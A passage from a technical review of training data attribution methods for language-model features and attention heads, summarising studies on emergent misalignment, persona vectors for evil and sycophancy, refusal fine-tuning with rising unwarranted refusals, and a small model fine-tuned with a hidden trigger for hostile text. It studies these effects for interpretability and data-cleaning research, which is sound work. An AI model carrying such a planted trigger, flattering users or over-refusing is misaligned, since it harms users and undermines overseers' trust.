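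The choice of probe set may matter more than any of this. Researchers often use the inputs that activate a feature most strongly, so any bias in the dataset they searched carries over into the attribution. For neuron 221 in BERT, using the top Quora questions and using the top Wikipedia sentences could produce very different rankings of training examples, and a researcher who had seen only one set of inputs would have no reason to suspect this.

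Top inputs also cover only a feature's highest activations, and the training texts that raise those aren't necessarily the ones that make the feature respond to ordinary inputs. A simple precaution is to compute the ranking with several probe sets, drawn from different datasets and activation ranges. If the rankings differ, a single list of "the training data behind the feature" would be misleading.

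### Why an inactive feature gives no gradient

Many SAE encoders end with a ReLU, so a feature's activation is $f=\max(0,u)$, where $u$ is its pre-activation. If $u=-0.5$ on a probe input, a slight change in the model's weights might move $u$ to $-0.49$ or $-0.51$, but $f$ stays at zero, so its gradient is zero. If the feature is inactive on the whole probe set, every training example gets a score of zero, whatever it contributed to the feature. The same happens with TopK features whose pre-activations are well below the $k$ largest.

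This is a good reason to choose probe inputs on which the feature is active, but it also limits what the method can find. At an early checkpoint, before the feature responds to any of the probes, all scores are zero even if some training examples are about to make it active. One could differentiate $u$ instead, since it can change when $f$ doesn't, for example by rising from $-5$ to $-4$. But for the same reason, its gradient measures something slightly different from the effect on the feature's activation.

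The training examples have a similar problem. If an ordinary ReLU neuron is inactive on a training text, the gradient of that text's loss with respect to the neuron's incoming weights is zero, so a score that counts only effects through those weights is also zero. Such a score would exclude the toy model's Windows file paths, while a score that covers earlier layers could include them.

### A calculation with two training examples

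An example can also activate a unit strongly and still get a score of zero. Suppose a unit has two weights, $w=(w_1,w_2)$, and its activation on an input $x$ is $\max(0,\,w\cdot x)$. Its loss on a training example with target $y$ is $\tfrac12(\text{activation}-y)^2$. The probe is $(1,0)$, so the activation on the probe is $w_1$ when $w_1$ is positive.

There are two training examples:

- Example A has $x=(3,0)$ and $y=3$.
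- Example B has $x=(1,1)$ and $y=2$.

When the unit is active, the gradient of the loss is $(\text{activation}-y)\,x$. We replace $H$ with the identity matrix to keep the numbers simple. The score times the learning rate $\eta$ is then the change in the probe activation after one step of gradient descent on the example being scored.

| Weights | Example | Activation | Loss gradient | Change on the probe |
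|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.5,\,0)$ | A | 1.5 | $(-4.5,\,0)$ | $+4.5\eta$ |
| $(0.5,\,0)$ | B | 0.5 | $(-1.5,\,-1.5)$ | $+1.5\eta$ |
| $(1,\,0)$ | A | 3 | $(0,\,0)$ | $0$ |
| $(1,\,0)$ | B | 1 | $(-1,\,-1)$ | $+\eta$ |

At $w=(1,0)$, A activates the unit three times as strongly as B. But the unit already gives the right answer on A, so the loss gradient is zero and A has no influence. B has an influence because the unit still makes an error on it.

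At the earlier point, $w=(0.5,0)$, a step on A raises the probe activation three times as much as a step on B. If the unit got from there to $(1,0)$ by training on these two examples, all of the change must have come from steps on A, because a step on B would also have raised $w_2$, which is still zero. So the top activating example can have a score of zero at the end of training even though training on it produced the feature.

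To give A credit for this, one has to add up its effects during training. TracIn, a method that Pruthi and colleagues proposed in 2020, does this for the loss on a test example. For a feature, the same sum would be

$$-\sum_{t:\,z_t=z}\eta_t\,\nabla f(P;\theta_t)^{\top}\nabla L(z;\theta_t),$$

where the sum covers the training steps that used $z$. Researchers usually have only a few saved checkpoints, so they have to approximate it.

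Replacing $H$ with the identity also affects the scores. With the actual Hessian of the average loss on A and B, B's score at $(1,0)$ is zero as well. Changing $w_1$ would worsen the fit to A, so the best way to correct the error on B is to raise $w_2$. The probe activation doesn't depend on $w_2$.

Retraining without A gives another answer. If the unit starts at $(0.5,0)$ and trains on both examples in small steps, it ends at $(1,1)$, where it fits both, and the probe activation is 1. Without A, the weights only need to satisfy $w_1+w_2=2$. Both rise by the same amount, so the unit ends at $(1.25,\,0.75)$ and the probe activation is 1.25. Leaving out A therefore makes the feature stronger on the probe, even though each early step on A raised it. Training on B alone is enough to produce the feature, but the first weight rises past 1 because A no longer constrains it. TracIn would describe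 the original run, which differs from what would have happened without A.

Now suppose we remove A and continue training from the finished weights $(1,1)$. The weights don't change, because the unit already fits B perfectly. The influence score at $(1,1)$ is also zero, so it matches the result of continued training, not the result of retraining from the original starting point.

### How well the estimates match retraining

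Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that much the same thing happens in real networks. They split the mismatch between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from scratch and continuing from the finished weights, as in the example above.
- The proximity gap comes from damping, which penalises moving away from the finished weights.
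- The non-convergence gap arises because the original training stopped early. Further training changes the model whether or not one deletes an example.
- The linearisation error comes from using a straight line to estimate a curved response.
- The solver error comes from approximating the inverse of the Hessian.

To measure these parts, Bae and colleagues trained networks on several tasks. For each network, they deleted one random training example and repeated this 20 times. The estimates worked well for logistic regression. For neural networks, the first three parts were larger than the last two on every task. In a small two-layer transformer trained on news text, the non-convergence gap was the largest.

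They argue that the first three parts aren't errors, because influence functions are a good estimate of something else, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Computing the PBRF for a deleted example involves adjusting the finished model's weights to raise the loss on that example, with penalties for changing the model's predictions on the training data and for moving the weights. The PBRF is the effect of making a finished model partly forget an example while keeping the rest of its behaviour the same.

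For five image classifiers trained on handwritten digits, they compared the estimated change in test loss with the change from each procedure. These are the correlations:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from finished weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
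| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With so few deletions, one shouldn't read much into any single number in the first two columns. But the contrast with the last column is hard to miss. (The correlations between rankings are less impressive for some networks, with 0.52 for LeNet and the PBRF.)

Bae and colleagues consider the PBRF good enough for many practical purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. It seems to me a poor substitute for retraining from scratch when studying how a feature formed. The PBRF starts from a model that already has the feature and keeps the model close to that state, whereas studying how the feature formed requires considering a different training history.

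Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss "the formation of complex circuits" and any large reorganisation of a model's representations. They checked that EK-FAC estimates the PBRF about as accurately as the slower iterative method, but did not test how well the PBRF captures what happens in training. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) finds that influence functions' predictions become less accurate the longer training continues after the change, and concludes that they hold only for a limited amount of fine-tuning.

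Some of the mismatch may come from retraining itself. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that two training runs on the same data usually produce different models, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Deleting one example from a large dataset has a tiny effect in comparison. They call leave-one-out retraining "not broken, just noisy", and propose comparing the distributions of many models trained with and without the example. When they did this for a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, their gradient-based predictions were closer to the retrained models than the original models were.

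Comparing distributions can also reveal effects that don't show up in the average. In a simple regression task, deleting one data point shifted the average prediction most, while deleting another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. Similarly, a training text could have little effect on a feature's average strength but still affect how reliably the feature forms.

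Mlodozeniec and colleagues also offer a better theoretical reason to use influence functions on neural networks. They begin with unrolled differentiation, which follows an example's effect through the actual training run. Each step adjusts the current estimate of that effect for the curvature of the loss and adds a new contribution if the example is in that batch. They prove that, late in training, this estimate converges to the influence-function formula plus a component in directions where the loss is flat. The proof allows the loss to have more than one minimum, but it requires that the weights settle at a local minimum with steadily shrinking steps and that the example's gradient have no component in the flat directions.

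In the test on the concrete data, the correlation between the two methods reached about 90% late in training. This is encouraging, but both methods are linear approximations, so the figure doesn't measure how well either agrees with retraining. The result also comes from the end of a long training run, while training for large language models usually stops well before reaching a minimum.

Influence functions leave out a component that depends on the history of the training run, which is what one would want to know about how a feature formed. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that this component had almost no effect on the outputs they measured. It's unclear whether it also has little effect on a feature inside a language model.

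Influence scores also work less well for large groups of examples. Each score estimates the effect of removing one document while the others remain, so adding up the scores of all the LaTeX documents in the Pile can greatly underestimate the effect of deleting them all. Bae and colleagues found that the linearisation error rose sharply as they removed more of the data.

### A test with filtered training data

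Deleting one example has an effect too small to measure reliably, so Sindlinger and colleagues deleted whole categories of examples. They chose a learnable property, such as a grammatical rule, and removed every sentence they could find with that property from the training data. They trained one model on the full data and another on the filtered data. Then they picked test cases that only the first model got right and checked whether influence functions linked these cases to the removed sentences.

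The models used the GPT-2 architecture and were trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. Each grammatical test case was a pair of sentences, such as "The boy hurt himself" and the incorrect "The boy hurt herself". Sindlinger and colleagues scored about five million training sentences, subtracting each one's influence on the incorrect sentence from its influence on the correct one. They then counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the property.

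The results for the model with the most training data varied a lot:

| Property | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy, filtered data | Top ten with the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | up to 86% |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | up to 51% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | up to 51% |
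| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | up to 30% |

The last column gives the upper end of the results for three ways of approximating the Hessian. K-FAC did best on all four rules. The simplest method, which replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix as in the two-example calculation, did worst, so correcting for curvature seems worthwhile.

A keyword search called BM25 did even better on pronouns like "himself". All of its top ten sentences had the property, compared with at most 30% for influence functions. This is probably because the two sentences in a pair differ only in the pronoun, which is an ideal search term. BM25 matched the best influence method on word order in questions and did worse on the other two rules.

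Facts were harder to trace to training sentences. At most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, and the figure was 26% for a model trained on Wikipedia. With K-FAC on the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two. Filtering also had little effect, lowering accuracy by less than four percentage points. There were only 52 facts in one corpus and 261 in the other that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong.

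Some of the top sentences probably ranked high because of how Sindlinger and colleagues rescaled the gradients. They gave all gradients the same length so that a few very large ones wouldn't dominate the ranking, but this also gives a single name more weight in a very short text. Of the top sentences for facts, 22% were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

These percentages don't measure the accuracy of influence functions, because a sentence without the property may still have helped the model learn it. For the pronoun rule, "the boy hurt his knee" counts as a miss, although it could teach the model that "boy" goes with "his" and "himself". Most of the misses for the grammatical rules had some connection of this kind. Finding out whether these sentences mattered would require removing them too and training again. Sindlinger and colleagues tested the effect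 of the category they had filtered out, not of the sentences that scored highest.

The experiment also used the loss on whole sentences rather than a feature's activation. The loss on "The boy hurt himself" depends on how well the model predicts every word, so many training sentences can affect it for reasons unrelated to the pronoun. Sindlinger and colleagues found that subtracting the influence on the incorrect sentence was essential for two of the four rules. Differentiating a feature's activation might avoid some of this problem. They cite work on Concept Influence, a similar method, as evidence that it finds relevant examples more directly.

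A comparable test for feature 9500 would be to train Pythia-70M without LaTeX documents, fit a new SAE and check whether a LaTeX feature still appears. If it doesn't, one could count how many of the original feature's highest-scoring training texts contain LaTeX, then remove the texts without LaTeX to see whether they also helped produce the feature. It would be worth repeating the test with several random starting points, since Sindlinger and colleagues trained only one model of each kind.

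## When ranking by activation gives the same answer as gradient attribution

Ranking training texts by activation takes much less compute than scoring them by influence. If the two rankings always agreed, influence scores would be unnecessary, and a list of the training examples that most activate a feature would also be an estimate of which examples strengthened it.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) work out how the two rankings are related by simplifying the influence formula until only an activation is left. They then compare the full and simplified versions by retraining models.

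### From an influence score to a dot product

Kowal and colleagues object that a ranking based on the loss on a single test text depends too much on that text's wording and favours training examples that happen to share words with it. They replace the loss with the activation of a direction $v$ that stands for a concept. The direction can come from an SAE or from a linear probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. If $a(x)$ is a layer's activation vector on a probe input $x$, the activation of the direction is $v\cdot a(x)$, and the score of a training example $z$ is

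$$-\nabla_\theta\big(v\cdot a(x)\big)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z).$$

They call this score Concept Influence. (They print it without the minus sign.)

Four simplifications reduce this score to a ranking by activation. The first replaces the Hessian $H$ with the identity matrix. The score is then the dot product of two gradients, and it ignores how a change that helps on $z$ would affect the fit to the rest of the training data. In the two-example calculation, using the actual Hessian changed the score from positive to zero.

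The chain rule then splits each gradient into two parts. Let $J_x$ be the matrix of rates at which the activations on $x$ change with each weight, and $J_z$ the same matrix for $z$. The score becomes

$$-v^{\top}M\,\nabla_a L(z),\qquad M=J_xJ_z^{\top},$$

where $\nabla_a L(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$ with respect to the layer's activations. The matrix $M$ links the training text to the probe. Take the direction in activation space that would lower the loss on $z$. Multiplying it by $M$ gives, up to the step size, the shift that one training step on $z$ produces in the activations on $x$.

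$M$ takes a lot of compute to calculate, so Kowal and colleagues replace it with the identity matrix too. This assumes that a step on any training text shifts the probe's activations in exactly the direction that would lower the loss on that text. But a step on an algebra problem might hardly affect the activations on a question about revenge. The replacement also removes the probe $x$ from the formula, so the choice of probe set no longer has any effect, even though it can completely change an influence ranking.

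What remains is $-v\cdot\nabla_a L(z)$, which still requires a gradient. In fine-tuning, $z$ consists of a prompt $p$ and a training answer $y$. Write $y'$ for the answer the model itself gives to $p$. The next simplification replaces the loss gradient with a difference between two activation vectors:

$$v\cdot\big[a(p,y)-a(p,y')\big].$$

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a large loss gradient goes with a large gap between the activations on the training answer and those on the model's own answer. The loss gradient depends on how later layers use the activations, but the gap does not. If later layers don't use $v$, the loss gradient along $v$ is zero, however large the gap is. Anthropic already used the formula, under the name Projection Difference, in its work on persona vectors, which are directions for character traits.

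Dropping the model's own answer leaves $v\cdot a(p,y)$, which Kowal and colleagues call Vector Filter. In a summary on the website of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, Kowal and colleagues describe it as a linear probe for finding maximally activating data. It is the same kind of ranking that produces a feature's list of top examples, with the fine-tuning data as the scanned dataset. (An SAE feature's activation also involves a bias and a ReLU or TopK cutoff, so the match is exact only for plain directions.)

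If the score leaves out the model's own answer, it doesn't measure whether the model had anything left to learn from $z$. A training answer can rank at the top because it closely resembles what the model already writes, and fine-tuning on it will then change very little. Example A in the two-example calculation was an extreme case, with the highest activation and a loss gradient of zero.

### When the order survives

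Kowal and colleagues call Projection Difference and Vector Filter first-order approximations of Concept Influence, but their derivation does not bound the error from any of its simplifications. Only the order of the examples matters for a ranking, so dropping a term that is about the same for every training example does no harm.

Suppose three training answers, P, Q and R, have activations of 6, 4 and 2 along $v$. Whether the model's own answers matter depends on how much they vary:

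| Training answer | Activation | Own answer, model A | Difference | Own answer, model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Q | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| R | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Vector Filter and Projection Difference give the same order for Model A because its own answers all have the same activation. Model B already answers the first prompt much as P does, so P drops from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

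An ordinary chat model is probably close to model A for a trait like evil, since it rarely gives evil answers to anything. Sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with the user, is different because many models already show some of it.

Replacing $M$ likewise does little harm if all the training texts affect the probe in similar ways, which is more likely when they resemble one another and the probe.

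### Filtering the data and training again

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods by fine-tuning two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on datasets that cause emergent misalignment. Each dataset mixed ordinary answers with an equal number of one kind of misaligned answer: extreme political opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, or wrong solutions to problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths questions. Another language model scored the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 to 100 for evil and for sycophancy.

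The directions $v$ were persona vectors for these two traits. The researchers used the fine-tuned model's answers that showed the trait most strongly as the probe set for the gradient methods. Results were similar whether they used the top answer or the top five. They approximated the Hessian with EK-FAC and usually included only the attention layers' weights, which took less memory than those of the multilayer perceptrons and worked about as well.

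They then ranked the training examples with each method, removed the highest-scoring ones and fine-tuned again. If the ranking is good, the trait should become weaker. They also removed the lowest-scoring examples, which should make the trait stronger.

In the second test, fine-tuning Qwen on the whole insecure-code dataset produced an evil score of about 1, while fine-tuning it on a small, high-scoring part of the dataset produced a score of about 10. The ordinary examples in the full dataset evidently diluted the effect.

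Vector Filter and Projection Difference did well when the training data was close to the questions used to measure the trait. For evil in Qwen, both did better than ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice. On the GSM8K mistakes, Vector Filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples. (The paper is inconsistent about Projection Difference on this dataset. One passage cites its strong performance, while another calls it less reliable there than influence-based methods.)

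An example from the dataset suggests why. Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, so she sells 72 in total. The misaligned answer doubles 48 instead of halving it and gets 144. This answer contains only an arithmetic mistake, so it probably activates the evil direction only weakly. Fine-tuning on many such mistakes can still make a model's answers to other questions worse. An example can strengthen a direction that it barely activates, as the Windows file paths do in the toy model.

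The activation-based methods did better in the other settings. For sycophancy in Qwen, Projection Difference and Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets, and Projection Difference was the best method on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest that this is because the original model was already somewhat sycophantic, with a score of about 5, so subtracting the model's own answer helped. In Llama, ordinary influence functions did worse than the methods that use a vector. The insecure-code dataset caused no misalignment to trace in Llama.

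It's unclear how much better Concept Influence is than ordinary influence functions. According to the abstract, Concept Influence and its approximations perform comparably to influence functions, but according to the results section, Concept Influence outperforms influence functions across all domains and traits. "Comparable" seems safer, since Concept Influence performed slightly worse at some points in a later experiment with real data.

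The filtering test is also fairly easy to pass. Half of each dataset was deliberately bad, so a method could do well by telling bad answers from good ones, even without measuring how each answer would change the model. A vector built to detect evil text can probably do this for conspiracy theories and dangerous medical advice. Ranking examples within the bad half is harder, and the insecure-code result gives only indirect evidence about that.

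### Cost and agreement

The case for activation ranking is mostly one of cost. These are the times for scoring 1,000 examples from the opinions dataset:

| Method | Score | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Vector Filter | Activation on the training answer | 57 |
| Projection Difference | Activation minus that on the model's own answer | 142 |
| Influence functions | Effect on the loss, with Hessian | 1,161 |
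| Concept Influence | Effect on the direction's activation, with Hessian | 1,170 |

The last two figures exclude the time needed to prepare the inverse Hessian. At these rates, a million examples would take Vector Filter about 16 hours and Concept Influence about two weeks. Projection Difference spends most of its extra time generating the model's own answers.

The methods often gave similar filtering results, but their rankings differed. On three of the four datasets (all but medical advice), scores from Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.45. The three methods that use $v$ nearly always agreed with one another more than the two activation-based methods agreed with ordinary influence functions. The choice of what to measure therefore seems to affect the ranking a great deal, perhaps as much as the choice between activations and gradients.

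Kowal and colleagues conclude that gradient-based and activation-based methods capture different notions of influence. But part of the disagreement may arise because the activation-based methods use only the model before fine-tuning, while the gradient methods use test answers from the fine-tuned model. The researchers acknowledge that comparing the two models more systematically would help separate the effect of the method from the effect of training.

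Rankings that differ this much can still remove enough bad data to weaken a trait, so a successful filtering test doesn't confirm that any particular example is ranked correctly. This may not matter for cleaning a dataset, but it matters more for finding out which documents were responsible for a feature.

### Ranking real conversations

Activation ranking did best in a more realistic experiment. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Base on the English part of OpenAssistant Conversations (OASST1), a public collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and rated for training chat assistants. About 2 to 3% of the collection is toxic. The model's score on an instruction-following test rose from 38 to 67, and its evil score rose from about 0.5 to 2.3.

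They then fine-tuned the model on only the 5% of the data that Vector Filter ranked as safest. The instruction score was again 67, but the evil score was 0.8, the best combination of any method. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions when they kept very little data, though the difference was within the error bars. It did better once they kept more than 10%.

This result is useful for anyone preparing training data, but it is weaker evidence about which conversations made the model worse. The evil score generally rose with the amount of training data, so some of the improvement probably came from training on less data. The whole difference is also only 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. And the task was to keep the examples with the lowest activation, which doesn't require the top of the ranking to be in the right order.

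### When the model already knows the answer

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) tested more directly what goes wrong when one picks examples with high activation. It studied abstention, which is declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. Luo, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned four open-weight models with 1 to 7 billion weights, then used influence functions to rank the training examples by their effect on 300 model responses that declined to answer.

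They also found a direction in the activations that tracks whether a question is unanswerable. The examples at both ends of the influence ranking had much higher activations along this direction than typical training examples, but not the most extreme activations, so a list of the top activating examples would have missed many of them.

Luo and colleagues compared choosing training examples by influence with choosing them by highest activation. They took equal numbers of examples with each method, kept the prompts, replaced the answers and retrained the model. When the new answers encouraged the model to reply regardless, both sets of examples weakened abstention about equally. When the new answers were abstentions, the examples chosen by influence strengthened abstention much more than those with the highest activation, which added little.

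The likely explanation is that many examples with high activation already had refusals as answers, so replacing them with other refusals taught the model almost nothing. Luo and colleagues call this a natural explanation and don't test it separately, but it fits well with Vector Filter's main weakness. The comparison is imperfect because their influence scores targeted the probability of an answer rather than the activation of the direction.

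Their results for influence functions are less encouraging when examples are deleted, a test closer to the question of what made a feature form. Deleting 2.5% of the data or doubling its weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. In a follow-up on refusing harmful requests, one model scored 0.841 on the HarmBench safety test after normal fine-tuning. Deleting the examples estimated to help most lowered the score to 0.825, but deleting random examples lowered it further, to 0.806.

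This is consistent with the filtering results in *Concept Influence*, but it suggests that they may not carry over to ordinary data. *Concept Influence* tested removing much larger shares of the data, and half of each dataset was there to cause the trait. In ordinary data, the examples that matter are rarer and many others teach the same thing.

### Imitating retraining in activation space

*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) also avoids gradients with respect to the model's weights but, unlike Vector Filter, is still meant to compare training sets. It divides the training data into overlapping subsets and, for each one, uses a frozen model's activations to learn a small adjustment that shifts the model's outputs roughly as extra training on that subset would. Applying each adjustment to a test text shows how much the subset would change the loss on that text. A sparse regression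 then estimates the contribution of single examples, assuming that contributions add up and that only a few examples matter for any one prediction. Dagli and colleagues checked the estimates against models trained on different subsets, using language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion weights. STRIDE's correlations were the highest in the comparison but still low, at 0.16 to 0.18. The next-best method reached 0.14 to 0.16 and was too slow to run on the largest model, where it would have taken an estimated 116 hours, compared with 9.9 for STRIDE. STRIDE estimates effects on the loss, so nobody yet knows how well it would work for a feature.

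### Strengthening a direction that already exists

In the main experiments of *Concept Influence*, the evil and sycophancy directions existed before fine-tuning. Removing fine-tuning data could therefore show which examples strengthened a trait, but not which ones produced the direction. Those would be in the model's earlier training data, which Kowal and colleagues did not change.

They also measured the trait in the models' answers. A model can give fewer evil answers because the direction is less active or because later layers respond to it less, and we can't tell which from the trait score.

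Activation ranking is particularly hard to extend to the question of how a feature forms. At an early checkpoint, before the model has learned the concept, the direction $v$ from the finished model may not correspond to anything, and a high value of $v\cdot a(z)$ would then be a coincidence. Ranking with the finished model avoids this problem but can miss texts that mattered only early in training.

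A small experiment in the appendix comes closer to studying how features form. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a story-writing model with 33 million weights to produce hostile text whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. They compared the model's features before and after using crosscoders, relatives of SAEs that can cover several layers at once, and counted a feature as new if its direction had changed a lot. They then ranked the training examples by their influence on these new features, without using any information about the trigger.

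Half the examples contained the trigger, so a random ranking would have an average precision of about 0.5. The ranking based on the new features reached 0.946. This is good evidence that influence on a new feature can be used to find the data that introduced a behaviour. But the researchers compared the ranking with known labels and did not retrain the model without the top examples. A feature's direction can also change because of how the dictionary was fitted, even if the model has learned nothing new.

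### Using features as labels for training data

Activations can also help describe training data after gradients have ranked it. Kowal and colleagues grouped Qwen's fine-tuning examples by which features they activated in an SAE for a Gemma model. For a test question about revenge, ordinary influence functions gave high scores to groups about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence gave high scores to groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. Removing whole groups and retraining changed the evil score more when the groups were chosen with Concept Influence.

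The SAE came from a different model, so its features were used only to describe the text, not to study how those features formed. Grouping documents this way does help, because deleting a single document rarely changes anything.

In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) calculate how training examples change the relationship between SAE features and a model's behaviour. They studied refusal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model. From an SAE with 12,288 features, they kept the 75 whose average activation differed clearly between harmful and harmless prompts. GPT-5.4-mini labelled these features by contrasting prompts. Two researchers checked 25 of the labels and gave them an average score of 0.76 out of 1.

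Habibi and colleagues then fitted a linear regression that predicts refusal from these features. Let $X$ hold the 75 activations for each test prompt, and let $Y$ hold the log-probability that the model answers "I can't". The coefficients are

$$W=U^{-1}X^{\top}Y,\qquad U=X^{\top}X+\lambda I,$$

where $\lambda$ keeps them from becoming too large. A positive coefficient means that the feature predicts refusal.

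They had 200 training pairs, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests with helpful answers. For each pair, they took one gradient step, measured the changes $\Delta X$ and $\Delta Y$ on the test prompts, and estimated the change in the coefficients as

$$\Delta W\approx U^{-1}\big[X^{\top}\Delta Y+\Delta X^{\top}(Y-XW)-X^{\top}\Delta X\,W\big].$$

So a training pair can change a coefficient by changing either how likely the model is to refuse (the first term) or how strongly the features respond (the other two). For example, feature 2286 responds to requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups. Refusals and helpful answers changed its activation about equally, but refusals had a larger influence on its coefficient because they made the model more likely to refuse. A high score for this feature is therefore mainly evidence about what the model does when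 the feature is active, and much less about what strengthened the feature.

Training the model to refuse "Compose a story about murdering a warthog" shifted a feature for violent scenes towards refusal, as one would hope, but unexpectedly also shifted a feature for religious and ethnic groups. Habibi and colleagues used such mismatches to flag training pairs that might be doing something unintended. They retrained the model without the pairs selected by an automatic threshold and, separately, without the flagged pairs that a human reviewer selected.

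Another language model judged the answers to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts:

| Model | Accuracy | Harmful prompts refused | Refusals that were warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 85.0% | 74% | 94.9% |
| All 200 pairs | 79.5% | 97% | 71.9% |
| Without pairs the threshold selected | 80.0% | 96% | 72.7% |
| Without pairs the reviewer selected | 84.0% | 96% | 77.4% |

The gain of 4.5 percentage points from human review amounts to nine of the 200 prompts, and the resulting model was still slightly less accurate than the original. On a larger test based on the probability of "I can't", it scored 86.7% against the original's 81.2%. The automatic threshold made almost no difference on either test, so the reviewer's judgement may have contributed as much as the scores did.

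Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare these results with the results of removing random pairs, trained with only one random seed, and may have used some prompts in both the selection and the test. The regression is also a rough summary of the model's behaviour. On the mixed set of harmful and harmless prompts, it was right 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome.

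*Correcting Influence* (Yu, Ghosal and Gan, 2026) estimates which SAE features link a training example to a prediction, and reports that these features matter more in ablation tests than those with the highest or most frequent activations. The calculation holds fixed all the weights up to the layer where the SAE reads the activations. Those weights compute the feature, so the scores exclude its formation by design. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* lets these weights change, but its SAE comes from the model before fine-tuning and has no entry for a feature that emerges later.

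## Tracing attention heads to pretraining data and testing the result by retraining

Most of the fine-tuning experiments started from models that already had the directions being measured. Chen and colleagues instead studied attention heads in small language models and changed the data from which the heads first formed. Their method, mechanistic data attribution (MDA), scores pretraining texts by estimated influence on a head. They then retrained the models with the highest-scoring texts removed or repeated.

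An attention head moves information between tokens. At each token, it spreads a total weight of 1 over that token and the earlier ones. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine how much weight each token gets, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head takes from those tokens and adds to the model's vector for the current token. Unlike SAE features, heads have a fixed place in the network, so they are easy to find again after retraining.

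### Setting up the measurement

To apply MDA, a researcher chooses a metric that shows when the unit forms, a probe function that measures how well the unit works on a set of inputs, and the model weights that belong to the unit.

The metric for induction heads is a prefix-matching score. Chen and colleagues take a block of 8 to 20 random tokens and repeat it once. For each token in the second copy, they measure the head's attention to the token that followed it in the first copy, then average this over 100 sequences. The score is about 0.1 early in training and reaches 0.4 to 0.5 once the head has formed.

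The probe function also uses repeated random blocks, but it measures what the head writes. Suppose the sequence is "lamp seven river lamp seven river". At the second "lamp", an induction head should attend to the first "seven" and make "seven" more likely as the next token. Let $r_t$ be the vector that the head adds at position $t$, $y_t$ the correct next token, and $W_U[:,y_t]$ the column of the model's output matrix for that token. Their dot product is the head's direct contribution to the model's score for $y_t$. With $n$ random sequences, the probe function is

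$$f(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\sum_{t}\Big\langle r_t\big(x^{(m)};\theta\big),\,W_U\big[:,y_t^{(m)}\big]\Big\rangle,$$

where the inner sum covers the positions at which the current token has occurred before. Random tokens are useful here because the model can't know from training that "seven" follows "lamp". It has to look back.

This function replaces the loss on a test text in the influence formula, and the gradients cover only the head's four matrices. In Pythia-14M, each of these has 128 × 32 entries, so the calculation uses about 16,000 of the model's 14 million weights. Chen and colleagues treat $W_Q$ and $W_K$ as one block because attention depends on their product. They score $W_V$ and $W_O$ separately and add the three results. This ignores any interaction between where the head attends and what it outputs.

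For previous-token heads, the probe function is the average attention to the preceding token in random sequences, and only $W_Q$ and $W_K$ count.

Chen and colleagues also tried a probe for induction heads that measured attention alone. The training texts it selected had a weaker effect when they retrained the model, so measuring copying as well as attention seems to matter.

The scores can also depend on the checkpoint. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) trained a Pythia-14M model, saved it every 100 steps, and used a different influence measure to estimate how strongly repetitive sequences affected one another. This influence increased as the induction heads formed, just after their induction scores began to rise, so the same texts would have shown much less influence on one another at an earlier checkpoint.

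### Deleting and duplicating samples

Chen and colleagues trained Pythia models of four sizes from scratch, saving frequent checkpoints. In each model, they picked the strongest induction head and scored every training sample in a window around the time the head formed. Each sample is 2,048 tokens long, and each training step uses 1,024 samples.

| Model | Steps in the window | Samples scored | Samples deleted | Samples duplicated |
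|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Pythia-31M | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Pythia-70M | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Pythia-160M | 0–799 | 819,200 | 80,000 | 100,000 |

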